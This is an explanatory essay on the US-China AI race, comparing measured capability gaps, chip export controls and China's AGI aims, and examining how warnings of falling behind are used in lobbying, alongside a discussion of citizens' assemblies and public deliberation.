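# The international AI race and the case for public deliberation before investment

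## What the AI race is and what public deliberation means

The AI race is a competition among states or companies to develop more capable artificial intelligence, or to put it to wider use, before their rivals do. The phrase usually refers to the United States and China, though American companies also race one another. Public deliberation is discussion in which citizens weigh evidence and opposing arguments to shape a decision. The practical question is whether a society should hold such a discussion before it pays for and deploys the most powerful systems, and whether it can risk the delay if its rivals do not wait.

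### The vocabulary

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. As of December 2026, frontier models include Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6 models. Compute means the chips and computing time developers use to train and run such models. Some developers keep their models closed, running them on servers they control and selling access over the internet. Others release open-weight models, publishing the weights (the numbers set during training) so that anyone can download, run and alter the models. The leading American models are mostly closed and the leading Chinese ones mostly open-weight, so people often compare open and closed models as a way of comparing China and the United States.

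Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society, set a lower standard, the level of the average person, in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast interview *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*. One small trial suggests that current models fall short of the higher standard. In 2026, staff at the research group Epoch AI gave six leading models eleven tasks from their own work, with about the context a new employee would get and one attempt at each. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that no model reliably met the group's standards. The best models handled coding and data analysis well but did worse at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results.

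Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every domain. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals for a long time. A common argument in Washington is that whoever reaches AGI first can gain both by setting it to work on improving AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. Under this argument, progress would then run at the speed of machines instead of programmers, a small lead would quickly widen into superintelligence, and its owner could break into any bank, power grid or encrypted system.

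Graylin calls this a false narrative, arguing that even an intelligent system needs data, tools and experiments to gain new knowledge, and that those take time. This objection is stronger in medicine or materials science, where physical processes limit the speed of research, than in hacking, one of the abilities that the argument relies on. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an offline test in which GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, reverse-engineered published security fixes and built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser, without human help and for about $1,000 each. The researchers could not repeat the result with Chrome. But anyone can download GLM 5.3, which weakens the argument's conclusion that the leader would gain lasting dominance. An ability that rivals can copy within months doesn't give anyone lasting dominance unless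 they can use it to secure that position before rivals catch up.

### Four contests under one word

Most people think of the AI race as the contest to build the most capable model. Companies compare models using benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, and the top place changes hands often. Graylin told the Council on Foreign Relations that a week or two at the top is almost meaningless, given how much more the leader spends than the followers. Of the contests in the AI race, this is the only one with a plausible finish line. That finish line exists only if a lead in capability can turn into a decisive strategic advantage; otherwise, the contest continues with each new model.

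Spreading AI through the economy is a different task. According to Graylin, China's AI Plus plan aims to bring AI into 70% of industry within four or five years and 90% within nine or ten. Meeting those targets would not end the competition. James Lindsay, who interviewed Graylin, compared AI to electricity and doubted that anyone could be said to have won the electricity race. A country that adopts AI late misses some years of benefit but still benefits afterward. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes China's interest in goals other than raw capability to constraints on the industry as well as to Beijing's policy.

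Militaries use AI to analyze intelligence, choose targets, operate drones, and attack and defend computer networks. Each side measures itself against an adversary, so an advance by one raises what the other needs. This contest has no finish line either, but its timing matters in a way that the timing of economic adoption does not, because a war may come while one side is ahead. The country with the best general model does not automatically have the best-equipped forces, because armed forces still have to buy a system, fit it into their equipment and train people to use it. A small model that runs aboard a drone may also be worth more to them than a large one in a distant data center.

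Finally, countries compete to supply the world with chips and models. Price and openness matter a good deal in this market. Graylin counts about 200,000 variants that users have made of Qwen, the open-weight model of the Chinese company Alibaba. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, went on sale in October 2026 at half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Graylin also points to a Chinese food delivery company that trained a very large model entirely on about 50,000 Huawei chips, which suggests that American limits on chip sales are less effective than their designers hoped. Suppliers can lose the market share they win, although switching is harder for customers who have built on one company's products.

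### Who leads at the end of 2026, and by how much

American companies build the most capable models. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Bogaart and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index in November 2026, beating the previous high of 169 set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The United States also has far more compute than China. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

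Epoch AI provides the most direct measure of the gap between the United States and China. Every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. The data appear to stop around December 2025, a long time ago in this field.

The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka gives a newer figure in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), using a different index, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. He takes an open-weight model's score and finds the first day a publicly available closed model had matched or beaten it. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.2 led all models with 368. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier, so the gap was about three months. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's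 Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Raschka's three-month figure does not exactly measure the gap between countries. Some Chinese companies keep their best models closed, and if one of those is better than Kimi, China is closer than the figure implies. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models. Such models would put the Americans further ahead or the Chinese closer, but outsiders cannot tell by how much.

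The gap looks wider in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) reports the gap using a version of Epoch AI's index that covers only that field. The best open-weight model at the time, GLM-5.3, scored 160 points. According to Mantell and Stewart, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, from March, scored 157, and GPT-5.5, from April, scored 162. Those models were seven and six months old by October, when the leading models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart advise caution, since some of the scores come from only a few tests, and the comparison predates the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights.

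### Why a gap in months depends on the measure

Some of the variation comes from the choice of dates. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4 and 93 days behind on December 3, although neither Kimi nor the model it had matched had changed. Measured to October 23, when paying customers could first use Kimi, the gap was 52 days. A gap measured to the present grows by a day every day until the follower releases a better model.

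Scores also jump from one model release to the next, so a follower's score rarely equals any earlier model's score. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous commentator scaling01 lists three ways to measure the gap despite this. An analyst can match the follower to the frontier model scoring just above it or to the one just below it, but these two methods err in opposite directions. The third way is to fit smooth trend lines to both groups and measure the gap between the lines, which scaling01 prefers.

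Whether a gap is measured in time or in capability can matter a lot, because a follower can be close in time and still be well behind in capability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the group's findings, puts the lag of open models in the first months of 2026 at four months, or eight points on the general index. Epoch AI also reports that the frontier had been rising by about 14 points a year since late 2024. At that pace, eight points would take nearly seven months. For the gap to be both four months and eight points, the frontier must have moved much faster than its trend in early 2026.

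The measured gap between open and closed models also depends on the type of test. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, an earlier version of the GLM model, on two kinds of hacking problem. On 70 short, single-skill tasks, it matched closed models released four months before it. In a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because there were fewer of them. Still, if AI will matter most for long unsupervised work, the gap of almost seven months may be more relevant. In December 2026 the institute found Kimi K3.1 Pro comparable to Claude Mythos 5, a model from June, on three new simulated networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs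 comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concludes that the gap has "broadly held".

Evaluators differ on how far behind another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, is. It was five months behind on AISI's short tasks. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested it on a wider suite of benchmarks in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. Such differences may arise partly because developers can see some tests but not others. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong forum post analyzing 17 benchmarks, finds open models four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. A likely reason is that public questions end up in training data, or that developers tune their models to them.

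Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 described the gap between the United States and China as "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7% ahead in March (Business Today, 2026). The same report found that American and Chinese models had traded the lead several times since early 2025. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's finding that every frontier model was American, unless the two used different measures. A small percentage lead can still represent a long time. On Epoch AI's index, a year of progress at the recent rate is only about 8% of the leading score.

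The 2026 measurements suggest that the best Chinese models trail the best public American ones by roughly three to eight months. The low estimate comes from general benchmarks and the high one from CAISI's older test, with most cybersecurity estimates in between.

### How deliberation differs from other ways of asking the public

Suppose a government is considering a subsidy for a data center that will train frontier models. A polling company could ask a thousand people about it this evening. The poll would be cheap and fairly representative, but most respondents would be giving a first reaction to a subject they had not studied. In a consultation, the ministry publishes its plan and invites written replies. Anyone can reply, but in practice this favors companies and campaign groups with staff to write submissions, and respondents never have to consider one another's arguments.

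A referendum gives the choice to the whole electorate, and the result is often binding. Voters do not choose the wording of the question, which usually calls for a yes or no, and they need not inform themselves before voting. Ordinary parliamentary debate includes evidence and opposing arguments, and members of parliament have the authority to decide. But they speak for parties, many know how they will vote before the debate opens, and citizens do not take part.

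Public deliberation is a way to find out what people would think after they had heard the evidence and argued it through. Its best-known form is the citizens' assembly, a group of people chosen by lot to hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. Organizers usually adjust the draw so that the members resemble the population in age, sex, region and education. The members question witnesses from opposing sides and talk in small groups over several days or weekends, and they are free to change their minds. Public deliberation requires an exchange of reasons and some connection to a decision that is still open, but it does not require selection by lot, so a well-run series of town meetings could also count.

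An assembly is small, its members are unelected, and whoever picks the question and the witnesses can bias the result, so governments tend to combine assemblies with other procedures. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion, a parliamentary committee considered the proposal, and voters decided the matter in a 2018 referendum.

### Who decides on AI investment now

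Company boards mostly decide how much to spend on chips and data centers and which models to train, and they answer to shareholders and lenders for the result. This is true to a surprising degree in China as well. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund whose founder had bought a large cluster of chips and then faced restrictions on using it for trading. Graylin told the Council on Foreign Relations that the Chinese government neither knew nor cared about the company until its models became famous. Graylin thinks a food delivery company's model began as its founder's side project.

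Governments have more say over release, but by then the developer has already spent the money on training. Chinese developers must get a model certified before offering it to the public, and Graylin says the regulator has checked more than 700. In the United States, according to Graylin, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to take a model offline within days of an executive order that was supposedly voluntary.

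Public bodies do take part earlier, but each handles only part of a project. Local authorities grant building permits, utilities and their regulators arrange the power, ministries and armed forces sign contracts, and legislatures vote on subsidies and tax breaks. A town council considers whether a site suits a data center, and a utility regulator considers whether the grid can carry the load, but neither is responsible for asking whether anyone should build the AI system that will be trained there.

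## Why governments compete to lead in AI

Governments leave most of the spending to companies, but they care a great deal about which country's companies lead. In their published plans, they cite growth, military strength, fear of depending on a rival, and influence over technical standards. Prestige matters too, though officials seldom list it as a reason. Military superiority and finishing first are the aims that do the most to turn ordinary industrial policy into a race, because two countries cannot both achieve them, whereas both can grow richer with AI.

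### Growth and military strength

In July 2017, China's State Council, the country's cabinet, explained why it wanted to lead in AI. DigiChina's *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan'* (2017) provides the full text in English. China faced slower growth and an aging population, and the State Council called AI a new engine of economic development. It set targets for the core AI industry of 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030. By 2030 it also wanted China to be the world's primary center of AI innovation. It left much of the choice of technology to companies and kept planning, funding and regulation for the state. The State Council also had a domestic motive that had little to do with rivals. It expected AI to help officials notice shifts in public mood early and preserve social stability.

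The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) promises an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance "all at once". Its policies are mostly about removing obstacles. Federal agencies are told to speed up permits for data centers and chip factories, and to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funding. The plan devotes a section to electricity because, according to the White House, American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has built out its grid.

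Governments compete to lead in AI partly because profits and skilled jobs gather where the leading firms are. They also treat wealth as a source of power. *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, a chapter in the 2021 final report of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, ties world leadership to having the most resilient and productive economic base. Growth by itself is a weak reason to race, since a country can prosper with technology invented elsewhere.

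That commission, a bipartisan panel of 15 technologists, executives, academics and security officials, made the military case for leading in AI. Its chair was Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and its vice chair was Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense. In their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, they feared that AI tools would be weapons of first resort in future conflicts. They did not think the United States could defend itself against such weapons without using AI throughout its own forces, and they wanted the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025. They asked for $40 billion for research, called it a modest down payment, and expected hundreds of billions in federal spending to follow.

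The Chinese plan of 2017 calls for civil-military integration, under which civilian and military researchers share results and equipment. An American official who reads it will assume that whatever a Chinese company invents may reach the Chinese army. A Chinese official can draw a similar conclusion from the White House's Action Plan, which calls for AI companies to help build secure data centers for the armed forces and for intelligence agencies to collect information on foreign frontier AI projects.

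Leading in AI models may not produce the military strength both sides want. Graylin notes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that a model can need more than 12 months to get through the Pentagon's certification for classified work. He cites reports that American planners used a 20-month-old Claude model for operations against Iran because newer models had not yet been certified. If that is typical, a lead of a few months is gone before the military can use the model, and a government whose motive is military would do better to fix its procurement.

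### Fear of depending on a rival

Both governments worry about depending on other countries, though for different things. The United States designs the best AI chips but has relied on Taiwan to make them. Schmidt and Work noted that a single plant, separated from China by 110 miles of water, produced the vast majority of the most advanced chips. A shortage of much simpler chips had already cost one American carmaker an estimated $2.5 billion. Schmidt and Work suggested about $35 billion in federal money and incentives to bring production to the United States. In 2022 Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act, which included $39 billion in subsidies for chip factories.

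China is more vulnerable to losing foreign supplies. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) told a Senate subcommittee that China imported more than $400 billion of semiconductors in 2024, more than any other good, including oil. Chinese leaders use the term "chokepoint" for technologies that foreigners control and could withhold. *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, 2024) reports that a state newspaper published a list of 35 such technologies, approved by the science ministry, in 2018. The government therefore pursues self-reliance by funding domestic chipmakers and pressing Chinese developers to use their chips.

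Closed models create a newer kind of dependence, because the supplier can switch them off. In September 2025 Anthropic barred users in China and any company, anywhere, that is majority-owned by Chinese entities. Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, presented this to senators as a patriotic duty. A minister in a third country could see the ban as a reason to want a model that runs on the country's own servers.

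### Standards and prestige

Technical standards are agreed specifications, such as those that let one company's phone connect to another's network. A country whose designs become the standard sells compatible equipment for years, and its assumptions about matters like privacy can travel with the equipment. China's 2017 plan counts standards among the things the developed countries were competing over and sets a goal of building China's own. The Action Plan answers with a program to export the "full stack", meaning chips, models, software and standards together, to any country willing to join an American alliance. The White House complains that Chinese companies have tried to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance, and tells American diplomats to resist. (Graylin writes that the American plan does not mention China. It does, and one of its headings promises to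 counter Chinese influence in international bodies.)

The dispute is partly about values. Schmidt and Work described China's use of AI for surveillance as a chilling precedent and wanted democracies to build privacy protections into the technology. The Action Plan directs a federal center to test Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party talking points. But a country that wants to spread democratic standards has more reason to sell good products widely, and perhaps cheaply, than to have the most capable model.

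Prestige is harder to document because leaders prefer to talk about security and jobs, but their rhetoric reveals it. The White House likens the AI race to the space race, and the State Council linked AI to "the great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation". The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission traces China's national technology projects back to the program that produced its atomic bomb in 1964, and says they are rooted in a fear of domination by technologically superior powers. *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (Klaassen and McDonald, 2026) connects Chinese enthusiasm for technology with a national story of recovery from a "century of humiliation" by foreign armies. Prestige also appears in policy as promises to lead the world by a set date, which make it awkward for a government to accept second place even when that would be safe and profitable.

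### How protection comes to look like a threat

A security dilemma arises when one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe, so they respond in kind. This can happen even if no state wants a conflict. The trade in AI chips since 2022 is the clearest example in this field.

The United States had a defensive reason to restrict chip exports to China. A chip that trains a model for drug discovery can also train one for planning missile strikes, and the seller cannot tell which use a buyer intends. In October 2022 the Commerce Department therefore began requiring licenses to export the most powerful AI chips, and the machines that make advanced chips, to China. The rules set limits on a chip's processing power and on how fast it exchanges data with other chips, because training a large model requires linking thousands of chips.

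The Chinese government saw the same rules as an attempt to hold back its whole economy. In March 2023 the State Council cited foreign "containment" as a reason to speed up self-reliance. Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, made slower versions for China that fell just under the limits, so the Commerce Department tightened the rules in October 2023 to cover those too. The day after Washington added further restrictions in December 2024, China banned exports to the United States of gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers need. It suspended that ban a year later as part of a trade truce.

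American policy then became less consistent. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, another chip that Nvidia had designed for China, and a few months later it let them resume. In early December Chhabra urged senators to keep the more powerful H200 out of China, and within a week President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it there. By then, after three years of controls, the Chinese government had come to regard American chips as a risk even when it could get them. It made companies seek approval before buying, and Graylin cites remarks by the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, suggesting that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China by the spring of 2026.

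Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing argues in *Beyond the AI Race* that once officials think of AI as a race, they read even the other country's precautions as offensive steps. Xiao also warns that AI poses a particular danger because a malfunctioning system can look like an attack, and these systems act so quickly that officials may have little time to find out which it was.

Chhabra implicitly rejects this picture. In his account, the Communist Party wants to dominate the most important technologies whatever Washington does, and to make the rest of the world dependent on China while depending on nobody itself. If he is right, there is no dilemma, because American restraint would reassure no one and only help a rival catch up. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and gains from controls that slow them, so his testimony is not disinterested.

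The dates support part of each account. China wanted its own chips before the controls. An industrial policy of 2015 set a target of 40% for the Chinese-made share of mobile phone chips, and the 2017 plan lists high-end chips among the country's weaknesses. The controls changed the position of Chinese companies, which until 2022 could buy better chips from Nvidia and had little reason to accept domestic ones. American aims are not purely defensive either. President Trump's preface to the Action Plan calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", which no rival government could read as a request for security alone.

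The controls seem to have slowed China's progress in AI somewhat. Chhabra told the senators that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and that manufacturers were probably making about a hundred times as many of them. Graylin replies that the gap between American and Chinese models shrank from more than a year to two or three months while the controls grew stricter. His figure is at the low end of the measurements, and even if it is right, the gap might have closed sooner with free trade in chips. But the controls have also built up a Chinese chip industry, which Graylin puts at one or two generations behind the West. As that industry grows, China depends less on the chips that Washington can withhold.

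### China's controls of October 2026

On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls of its own. The draft would add 40 technologies to an existing catalog, 23 in AI and the rest in solar power and biomedicine. It would ban exports of 14 of the 40 and restrict exports of the other 26, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The banned group includes the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve the armed forces, core government work or critical information systems. The restricted group includes designs for AI chips with stacked components.

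According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), China's draft rules on AI exports apply when a company deploys a restricted model overseas, but not when foreigners use one through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers is exempt. The commerce ministry promised simpler licenses for open-source exports and for Chinese companies that run their own computing centers abroad. It took comments until November 15 but required exporters to register certain transfers from the day it published the draft.

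These exemptions are consistent with a government that wants Chinese models to keep spreading while it holds back the parts it considers most sensitive. Officials had been considering the plan for some months. In July, Reuters reported that they had talked with companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, including unreleased ones. The Trivium China Podcast said at the time that Washington was moving to restrict the spread of the same models in the United States.

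The ministry gave misuse as one reason, in particular software that can write and alter malicious code by itself, and said the revision was routine and aimed at no particular country. Cui Fan, a professor of trade, spoke more candidly to Global Times, a state newspaper, complaining of countries that restrict China's research while forcing technology out of it. Cui said the catalog would stop others from cherry-picking Chinese advances. American officials have long justified their controls in much the same terms.

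AsiaOne reports that the hacking ability of the American company Anthropic's Mythos models also alarmed Chinese officials and led Chinese companies to try to build equivalents. A rival government has to plan for what the models can do, even though Anthropic did not make them to threaten China. Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, warned in China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology Amid US Trade Truce* (2026) that the United States could soon retaliate with restrictions of its own.

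States can ease a security dilemma by talking to each other. In September 2026, a month before the draft, the two governments set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other, similar to what Xiao had recommended. They had already agreed that humans would keep control of decisions on nuclear weapons. These measures lower the chance that one side mistakes the other's accident for an attack, but they do not limit what either may build.

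### Is China racing to AGI?

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, used its first recommendation to call for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to pursue AGI as a national goal. It asked Congress to fund the program and give multiyear contracts to leading AI and data center companies. It also wanted the Pentagon to give AI supplies a DX rating, which obliges manufacturers to fill those orders before any others. Reuters quoted one commissioner, Jacob Helberg, as saying that "China is racing towards AGI" (Martina and Tong, 2024).

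The commission's own findings hardly support Helberg. Its summary of China's AI work covers growth, unmanned vehicles, data processing and military decision-making. It describes both state-led and "ostensibly private" efforts to build advanced models, but does not identify a Chinese project to reach AGI. The Obsolete Newsletter, by a freelance journalist who covers the industry, said on the day of publication that the commission was calling for a militarized race based on "threadbare evidence".

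Later Chinese plans focus mainly on putting AI to use. The State Council issued the AI+ Initiative, the adoption plan that Graylin calls AI Plus, in August 2025. Its 70% and 90% targets are set for 2027 and 2030, somewhat sooner than the dates he gave. The 15th Five-Year Plan, which the National People's Congress approved in March 2026, continues that program and combines it with self-reliance in chips and other core technologies. Klaassen and McDonald conclude that Beijing treats AI as infrastructure. They point to 18 fully automated port terminals, with 27 more under construction, and to hospitals in nearly every province that use DeepSeek's models. Some of their examples, such as factory robots, are evidence of skill at automation in general more than of an AI policy.

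The way China distributes its chips is better evidence. Beijing has let many companies compete for a scarce supply, whereas a government in a hurry to reach AGI would be expected to pool the chips in one or two laboratories. Graylin describes companies that have to support themselves commercially, with Z.AI getting over 60% of its revenue from installing models on business customers' own machines and MiniMax getting about 70% from selling access abroad. The state has also slowed its own developers by holding up purchases of Nvidia chips and pushing some developers to adapt their models to Chinese hardware before release. Those choices delay progress at the frontier. They make sense for a government that puts independence ahead of speed, although independence might also let it race harder in the 2030s.

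Chinese AI companies, however, say they are pursuing AGI. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, has said in interviews that AGI is its goal. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors in February 2025 that AGI was the company's main objective, and that September he called superintelligence the ultimate goal. The best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones, which makes these statements harder to dismiss as slogans for recruits and shareholders. The state could also become more directly involved. Graylin, who is skeptical of the race narrative, accepts that Beijing can redirect private firms when it thinks a vital national interest is at stake.

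At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi Jinping told officials to "face up to the gap" in basic theory and core technologies and to seize the initiative in AI. Chhabra interprets this as China mobilizing to overtake the United States. Xi's remarks could equally describe an effort to end China's dependence on foreign suppliers, and the two efforts would look alike for several years.

China could have a secret program, since it built its atomic bomb in secret. But a frontier training run needs a great many chips, and they are scarce enough that diverting them would leave well-known companies short, which outsiders would probably notice. Open releases have been another reason to doubt that such a program exists, because a government that expected AGI to bring lasting dominance would not let its companies give their best models away. Beijing's October 2026 draft rules weaken that argument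 a little, and skeptics would have to reconsider if the final rules kept the strongest new models in China.

According to the public record, some Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, while their government is trying to lead in AI more broadly and prioritizes use and self-reliance over AGI. Nothing published shows that the state itself is racing to build AGI, which weakens the case for an American Manhattan Project as a response to a Chinese one. This is less reassuring to anyone who fears China getting AGI by any route, since a private company that succeeded would still answer to Beijing.

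### Countries that cannot lead but fear exclusion

Most governments have no prospect of building the best models. They worry about whether they will be able to buy the chips, use the models, and avoid taking orders from whoever supplies them. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would sort the world into three tiers for chip exports. Eighteen close allies would be able to buy freely, while India and even some EU members, such as Poland, would face limits on how many advanced chips they could import. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, before it took effect, but the rule had already shown how quickly Washington could ration the supply.

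India had begun to protect itself a year earlier, in March 2024, when its cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission. The program is worth about 104 billion rupees (roughly $1.25 billion) over five years and includes more than 10,000 AI processors for Indian startups and researchers to share. This is far too little to compete at the frontier, but it may be enough to train models in Indian languages and to keep engineers who could adapt an open model if a foreign company withdrew its closed one.

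The European Union has more money and similar fears. At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", large computing centers for training AI models. Graylin estimates that American technology companies have committed to spending more than $800 billion a year on AI. The gigafactories will not close that gap, but they would let European researchers and companies train and run models without renting from American firms, though the centers will almost certainly be full of American-designed chips.

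The United States and China both need the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and China cannot legally buy one because the Dutch government blocked those sales under pressure from the first Trump administration. The Action Plan now asks allies to adopt American controls and not to "backfill", meaning sell what American firms may not. For allies that refuse, the White House proposes tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, under which the United States claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology. ASML's machines contain American parts, so the Dutch have only limited freedom to choose their customers despite the company's monopoly.

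## Warnings of falling behind and what they do

People who favor a particular AI policy often argue for it by warning that their country is falling behind. They point to a rival's progress, present their policy as the remedy, and treat anyone who objects as helping the rival. But the rival can be gaining even if the proposed policy would not help. For example, China may well be catching up for reasons that blocking a safety law in California would not address.

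### From China's progress to policy at home

In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified to the US Senate after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. The hearing was about Facebook's duty to protect its users' privacy, but Zuckerberg also brought up China, telling senators that Chinese technology companies were "a real strategic and competitive threat". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes his warning that if Congress restricted work on technologies such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". He accepted, though, that companies should ask for special consent before using facial recognition.

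California's legislature passed a bill in 2024, SB 1047, that would have required developers to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose the bill because it would "let China take the lead on AI". For that to happen, the tests would have had to delay American developers by more than the seven months or so by which Chinese models have trailed on average. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. His main stated reason was that it singled out models by size and cost instead of by how risky their uses were. The warning about China may have influenced him, but his stated reasons do not show that it did.

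In March 2025, OpenAI responded to the White House's request for comments on its planned AI Action Plan. The company wanted faster construction of data centers, more use of AI by the government and looser copyright limits on training data. According to Transformer, its submission mentioned China more than 30 times and tied every proposal to competition with China. The link is plausible for data centers, since a country that cannot power them will train fewer models. It is weaker for copyright, because even if Chinese developers may train on books without paying for them, whether American companies should pay American authors is largely a question of fairness between those companies and authors. Sam Altman, who leads OpenAI, had made a similar argument to intelligence officials in 2017. He told them that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public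 money to keep up, but one official later decided that this was a sales pitch.

In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes the head of a technology trade group, who called the measure "important in the race against China", and advertisements with the line "we can't let China get the upper hand". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a paper on how talk of an arms race has affected American regulation, cites a Senate hearing in May 2025 at which the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell both spoke of beating China. Altman asked the same senators for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

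The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the budget bill. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done", but the vote shows that this is an exaggeration. But later that year, President Trump issued an executive order that, according to Public Citizen's *Generative Influence*, tries to stop states from regulating AI.

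In June 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the Economic Club of New York that "the biggest risk to AI is China getting ahead of us", according to *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026). He also said that the United States was ahead, and that China was willing to hold talks on AI only for that reason. This reasoning makes the warning very hard to satisfy, because a country must hurry whether it is behind or ahead, and even a rival's offer to talk becomes a reason to go faster.

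Trump reasoned the same way in September. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Altman and Elon Musk had agreed with him. When a reporter asked Trump about this the next day, he said that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep the lead "because whoever wins AI wins". He blamed the safety warnings on unnamed "negative forces" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). Within days he was calling the proposal a conspiracy that benefits China, while Chinese state media called it an American strategy to contain China (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*). The two charges cannot both be right, but each made it risky for people in the country where it was made to support a slowdown.

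Critics who don't run companies get similar treatment. In the spring of 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on international cooperation with two Chinese scientists, and conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Doug Kelly, who runs the American Edge Project, a Meta-funded advocacy group, said that lawmakers who called for more regulation were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. That may be worth checking, since governments do run such campaigns, but it doesn't answer Sanders's argument, which could be sound even if others find it useful.

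### A study of who uses the warning

*When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge and three co-authors, traces how technology companies and investors used the race with China to lobby for export controls, military contracts and lighter regulation. It compares what people said in advertisements, white papers and testimony to Congress from 2017 on with the contracts they won, the donations they made and the government jobs they or their associates took. The Transformer article is by one of the co-authors and draws heavily on the study.

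People have used the same warning about falling behind China to justify both restricting chip sales and expanding them, so fear of China is not what decides between the two policies. Under President Biden, officials who thought AGI might come soon and bring lasting dominance wanted to deny China advanced chips. Anthropic agreed with them. Under President Trump, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, defined winning as having the world run on American technology, and argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than on Chinese ones. Nvidia, which sells the chips, agreed with him.

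Military contractors are a more straightforward case. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. Scale won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and the software company Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The Pentagon requested about $800 million for AI in 2021 and $1.8 billion in 2024. Wang's comparison is doubtful if it included private money. Zhipu, one of China's leading developers, had raised about $2 billion by 2026, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Military budgets are harder to compare because China publishes little about its own.

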